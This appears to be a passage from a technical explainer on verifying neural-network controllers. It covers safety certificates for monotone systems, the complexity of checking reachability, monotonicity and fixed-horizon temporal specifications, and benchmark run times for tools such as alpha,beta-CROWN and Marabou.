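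Alavi and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as B and used a simulator to compute F. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables in about nine minutes and an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables in about 13 minutes. On a population model, two competing methods worked with two state variables but failed with three or more.

The method can take more computation than the size of these systems suggests. One traffic example with only two state variables needed 103,000 boxes when each check covered a single step. The larger examples avoid fine divisions by following runs for more than one step, up to 50,000 in the 1,000-variable traffic network. The choice of monotone network also mattered. On two large examples, a network with non-negative weights and a classical min-max network both failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours, while the team's own design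 succeeded in one minute and nine minutes. Above all, the method assumes that the loop is monotone without checking it, so the certificate may be wrong if the loop is not monotone.

A monotone controller does not guarantee a monotone loop. In congestion control, the controller raises the sending rate when conditions improve, but the higher rate then worsens conditions, so a sender that starts faster may end up slower. This happens in the loop around h, where the next rate, 1 − 0.5r, falls as r rises. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers non-monotone systems made of monotone parts. Its method finds a separate certificate for each part and combines them into a safety proof for the whole system if the links between the parts satisfy a further condition.

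## How hard is each type to verify?

None of the three types implies another in general, so a designer who wants all three guarantees has to check each one separately. In theory, the checks are equally hard for ReLU networks if the temporal specification covers a fixed number of steps and the environment is piecewise linear. Measured run times differ, but they often depend less on the type of specification than on the network, the number of conditions and whether the specification holds.

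### NP and co-NP

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such a certificate.

"Does some input violate the specification?" is a question of the first kind (NP). "Does the specification hold?" is the same question with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is of the second kind (co-NP). Researchers usually phrase reachability as a search for an input and monotonicity as a claim about all pairs of inputs, so the reachability result is stated in terms of NP and the monotonicity result in terms of co-NP. A problem is *complete* for its class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every other problem in the class.

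### Certificates for reachability

The obvious certificate for a violation is a counterexample, and the proof published with Reluplex, an early verifier, relied on it. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in that proof, because inputs are real numbers and the proof doesn't limit how many digits they need. They instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so finding an input that fits is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

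For the toy controller g(c) = ReLU(c − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(c − 0.9), the pattern "first ReLU on, second off" requires c to lie between 0.5 and 0.9, where the output is c − 0.5. Checking whether the output can reach 0.35 under this pattern means solving a few linear inequalities, and c = 0.85 satisfies them.

Reachability takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs there are, because a program can try every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. This rarely helps in practice, because each extra ReLU can double the number of patterns.

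Sälzer and Lange show that reachability is hard by encoding logic formulas as networks. They start from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r". Each network input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, but a box of inputs also contains every value in between. To rule those values out, two ReLUs compute |x − ½| − ½ for each input x. This is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so the output condition can require it to be 0. Reachability remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

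### Why monotonicity is just as hard

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, like proving an output bound. The proof of membership in co-NP is short. A violation consists of two inputs, so the certificate is an on/off pattern for each of two copies of the network, and a linear program again checks whether any two inputs with those patterns violate monotonicity.

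The other half turns a formula with m clauses into a network that is monotone only if no assignment satisfies the formula:

1. Each variable p has an input z_p. The network computes how true p is, as 2(z_p − ½) cut off at 0 and 1, and how true "not p" is, as 2(½ − z_p) cut off in the same way. At most one of the two is above 0.
2. Each clause adds up the values of its parts and cuts the sum off at 1.
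3. The network computes s(z) = ReLU(sum of the clause values − (m − 1)).
4. A further input t, between 0 and 1, enters only at the end. The output is ReLU(s(z) − t), and the specification says that raising t must never lower it.

If s(z) is positive, the clause values add up to more than m − 1. None exceeds 1, so each must be above 0, and every clause therefore contains at least one literal that is partly true. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 then satisfies the formula. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the formula gives s(z) = 1. So s is positive somewhere exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

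If s is zero everywhere, the output is ReLU(−t), which is 0 for every permitted t, so the network is monotone. If s(z) = 1 for some z, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the network is not monotone.

For example, suppose the clauses are "p or q" and "not p or not q". (Wurm's clauses have three parts, but the construction works the same way.) With p = 1 and q = 0, both clauses have the value 1, so s = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and the network is not monotone. If "p or not q" and "not p or q" are added, each of the four assignments violates one of the four clauses, so s is 0 everywhere and the network is monotone.

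A fast test for monotonicity would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability. The problem is hard even without near-misses, because each of these networks is either monotone or has an output that drops by 1, the largest drop possible. The specification also concerns only one input, t, so the general problem remains hard even when monotonicity is required in a single input.

Wurm (2025) had already stated the result for ReLU networks in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, a study of rules extracted from networks to explain them. That version covers more general orders between inputs and also uses two parallel copies of the network. In the hardness proof, Wurm explains why the network is zero everywhere when the formula is unsatisfiable, but does not spell out why monotonicity must fail when it is satisfiable. A network that is positive somewhere can still be monotone, and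 the later construction closes this gap by adding the input t.

### A fixed number of steps

The same reasoning applies to a chain of k copies. Suppose the surroundings are piecewise linear, so that one of a fixed number of linear formulas gives the next state. A counterexample to "the rate rises by step k" consists of a starting state and k − 1 reactions of the link. Its certificate lists, for each step, the network's on/off pattern and the formula that gave the next state.

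Given this list, every state and every output is a linear function of the starting state and the reactions. The violation adds k inequalities requiring that no output be positive. Together, these constraints form one linear program whose size is polynomial in the size of the chain. Checking the certificate therefore takes polynomial time, so the specification is in co-NP. It is co-NP-complete because with k = 1 it is an output bound.

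The words "there is a step" in the specification add no real difficulty, because there are only k steps to consider. If the rate has to rise at the same step in every run, a certificate of violation contains k runs, one for each step, in which the rate does not rise at that step. This certificate is still short enough.

This argument assumes that the problem description grows in proportion to k, as a chain-model does. A query that only states the number of steps can be far shorter than the chain it describes, since a seven-digit number can specify a million copies. Without a horizon, the general problem is undecidable.

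Questions that combine "there is" and "for all" over continuous quantities can be harder, even for a fixed k. An example is "Is there a starting state from which the rate rises, whatever the link does?" A single run can no longer prove or disprove the answer. Wurm's example is checking for a hidden backdoor, a patch that forces the same label on every image that contains it. If the patch's values come from a finite list, this problem is complete for a class one level above NP and co-NP, so it is probably harder than all three types.

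### Tanh, sigmoid and uncertain weights

The certificates above depend on linear pieces, which tanh and sigmoid units do not have. For the usual sigmoid-type units, Wurm concludes that verifying monotonicity is at least as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in co-NP. One difficulty is that solutions may be irrational, so they cannot always be written as fractions.

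Wurm sees this as the reason existing monotonicity checkers either accept only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness. This is only a lower bound on worst-case difficulty, and it does not prevent a verifier from proving many specifications of Aurora's tanh networks.

All these results also treat the weights as fixed. If memory faults can change the weights, the verification problem includes products of two unknowns, a weight and the value it multiplies. Verification then becomes as hard as solving polynomial systems, even for networks without nonlinear units, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed.

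### How far the hardness results reach

No method can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. The results do not establish how much more than polynomial time the worst cases require, or how hard any particular network is to verify.

A benchmark in this year's neural network verification competition illustrates the second point. Its 100 networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables and so up to 2^100 assignments. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each settled all 100 within a total limit of 2.8 hours per tool, so random formulas of this size are evidently not the worst cases.

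Problems in the same class can also differ greatly in size, since every extra copy of a network multiplies the number of on/off patterns. Good bounds rule out most of these patterns, so the actual amount of computation has to be measured.

### Run times in 2024

Lin and colleagues timed α,β-CROWN on a machine with a 32-core Intel Xeon processor, 256 GB of memory and an NVIDIA A30 graphics card. Each figure below is the average time in seconds over ten cases, counting any case that reached the 180-second limit as 180. A range covers several reachability templates.

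| Network | Reachability | Monotonicity | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, small | 2.2–3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Aurora, mid-size | 2.2–3.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Aurora, large | 2.2–2.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Pensieve (video), small | 5.0–5.1 | 6.8 | – |
| Pensieve, mid-size | 6.0–6.3 | 8.6 | – |
| Pensieve, large | 6.0–6.1 | 8.9 | – |
| Cardinality estimator, small | 12.3 | 35.1 | – |
| Cardinality estimator, large | 150.0 (7 timeouts) | 125.5 (4 timeouts) | – |

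For Pensieve, monotonicity took roughly 35% to 50% longer to verify than reachability, and for the small cardinality estimator it took almost three times as long. Reachability took longer for the large estimator, but only because more of its cases timed out. The three reachability cases that α,β-CROWN solved took about 80 seconds each, and the six monotonicity cases it solved took about 89.

Lin and colleagues conclude that monotonicity is harder to verify than reachability for both Pensieve and Aurora. The table supports this for Pensieve but not for Aurora, where the differences are small and neither type is consistently slower. Every Aurora average is at least 2.19 seconds, so most of that time is probably program startup.

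Marabou starts faster, so its times show the difference between the types more clearly. For the mid-size Aurora network, the NN4SysBench website lists average times of 0.04 to 0.05 seconds for reachability and 0.11 seconds for monotonicity. For the large version, the times are 0.10 and 0.23 seconds. Monotonicity took a little over twice as long, which is plausible because it involves two copies of the network.

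The times for temporal specifications look low because these networks are tiny, with 600 to 4,100 parameters. They are weak evidence of how long chains of larger or deeper networks would take, because α,β-CROWN could not load the benchmark's other chain-models.

Run times also vary widely within one type. The learned database index has only reachability specifications, but they differ in their number of entries. On the smaller index network, the average run time rose from 3.1 seconds with the fewest entries to 72.5 seconds with the most. Network depth also affects run time. The job scheduler Decima has only about 3,000 parameters, but its longest path has 217 operations. Its two reachability templates took 9.7 and 26.3 seconds to verify, longer than the large Pensieve network took with 527,000 parameters.

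### Why broken specifications are quicker to settle

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so cases that fail tend to take less time than cases that hold. On the small Aurora, the template whose ten cases all hold took 3.0 seconds on average, while one whose ten cases all fail took 2.2 seconds. Similarly, the mid-size chain, which passed every case, took longer than the large chain, which has almost three times as many parameters but failed every case.

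This matches the theory. A violation always has a short certificate, but unless NP = co-NP, some true specifications have no short proof for any search strategy to find.

The gap between finding counterexamples and proving specifications is wider for weaker tools. On the competition's 3-SAT networks, NNV, its successor n2v and PyRAT each found all 50 counterexamples. PyRAT also proved 39 of the 50 true specifications, but NNV and n2v proved none.

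But verifiers can settle a violated specification quickly only if counterexamples are easy to find. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard searches to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found 7. CORA found none, although it proved all 14 specifications that α,β-CROWN proved.

### The 2026 results

This year's competition included 194 problems from NN4SysBench, on 11 networks with up to 37 million parameters. Tools ran on cloud machines, and most entrants, including α,β-CROWN, chose one with an NVIDIA A10G graphics card. Time limits averaged 111 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN proved all 194, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121. No other tool proved more than 37. On one of the slower problems, α,β-CROWN took 35 seconds, NeuralSAT 68 and Vibecheck 225. PyRAT reached no verdict on that problem.

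The 2024 timeouts on the large cardinality estimator suggest that α,β-CROWN has improved, but the two sets of problems differ, so the size of the improvement is unclear. All 194 specifications hold, so they test a verifier's ability to prove specifications but not to find counterexamples.

The benchmark's description lists monotonicity specifications and limits on prediction error for the learned index, cardinality estimation and video streaming. It lists no temporal specifications or congestion controllers. The published results don't separate monotonicity from prediction error, so we can't use them to update the comparison between reachability and monotonicity.

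All 50 of the competition's monotonicity specifications on ACAS Xu fail, so they test how hard it is to find counterexamples but don't test how hard it is to prove monotonicity. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each found all 50 counterexamples, and CORA found 47.

A companion benchmark, `isomorphic_acasxu`, is more informative about proofs. Judging by its name, it compares ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. Of its 50 specifications, 46 hold. α,β-CROWN proved all 46, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. On the ordinary single-network ACAS Xu properties, each of these tools proved at least 137 of the 139 that hold.
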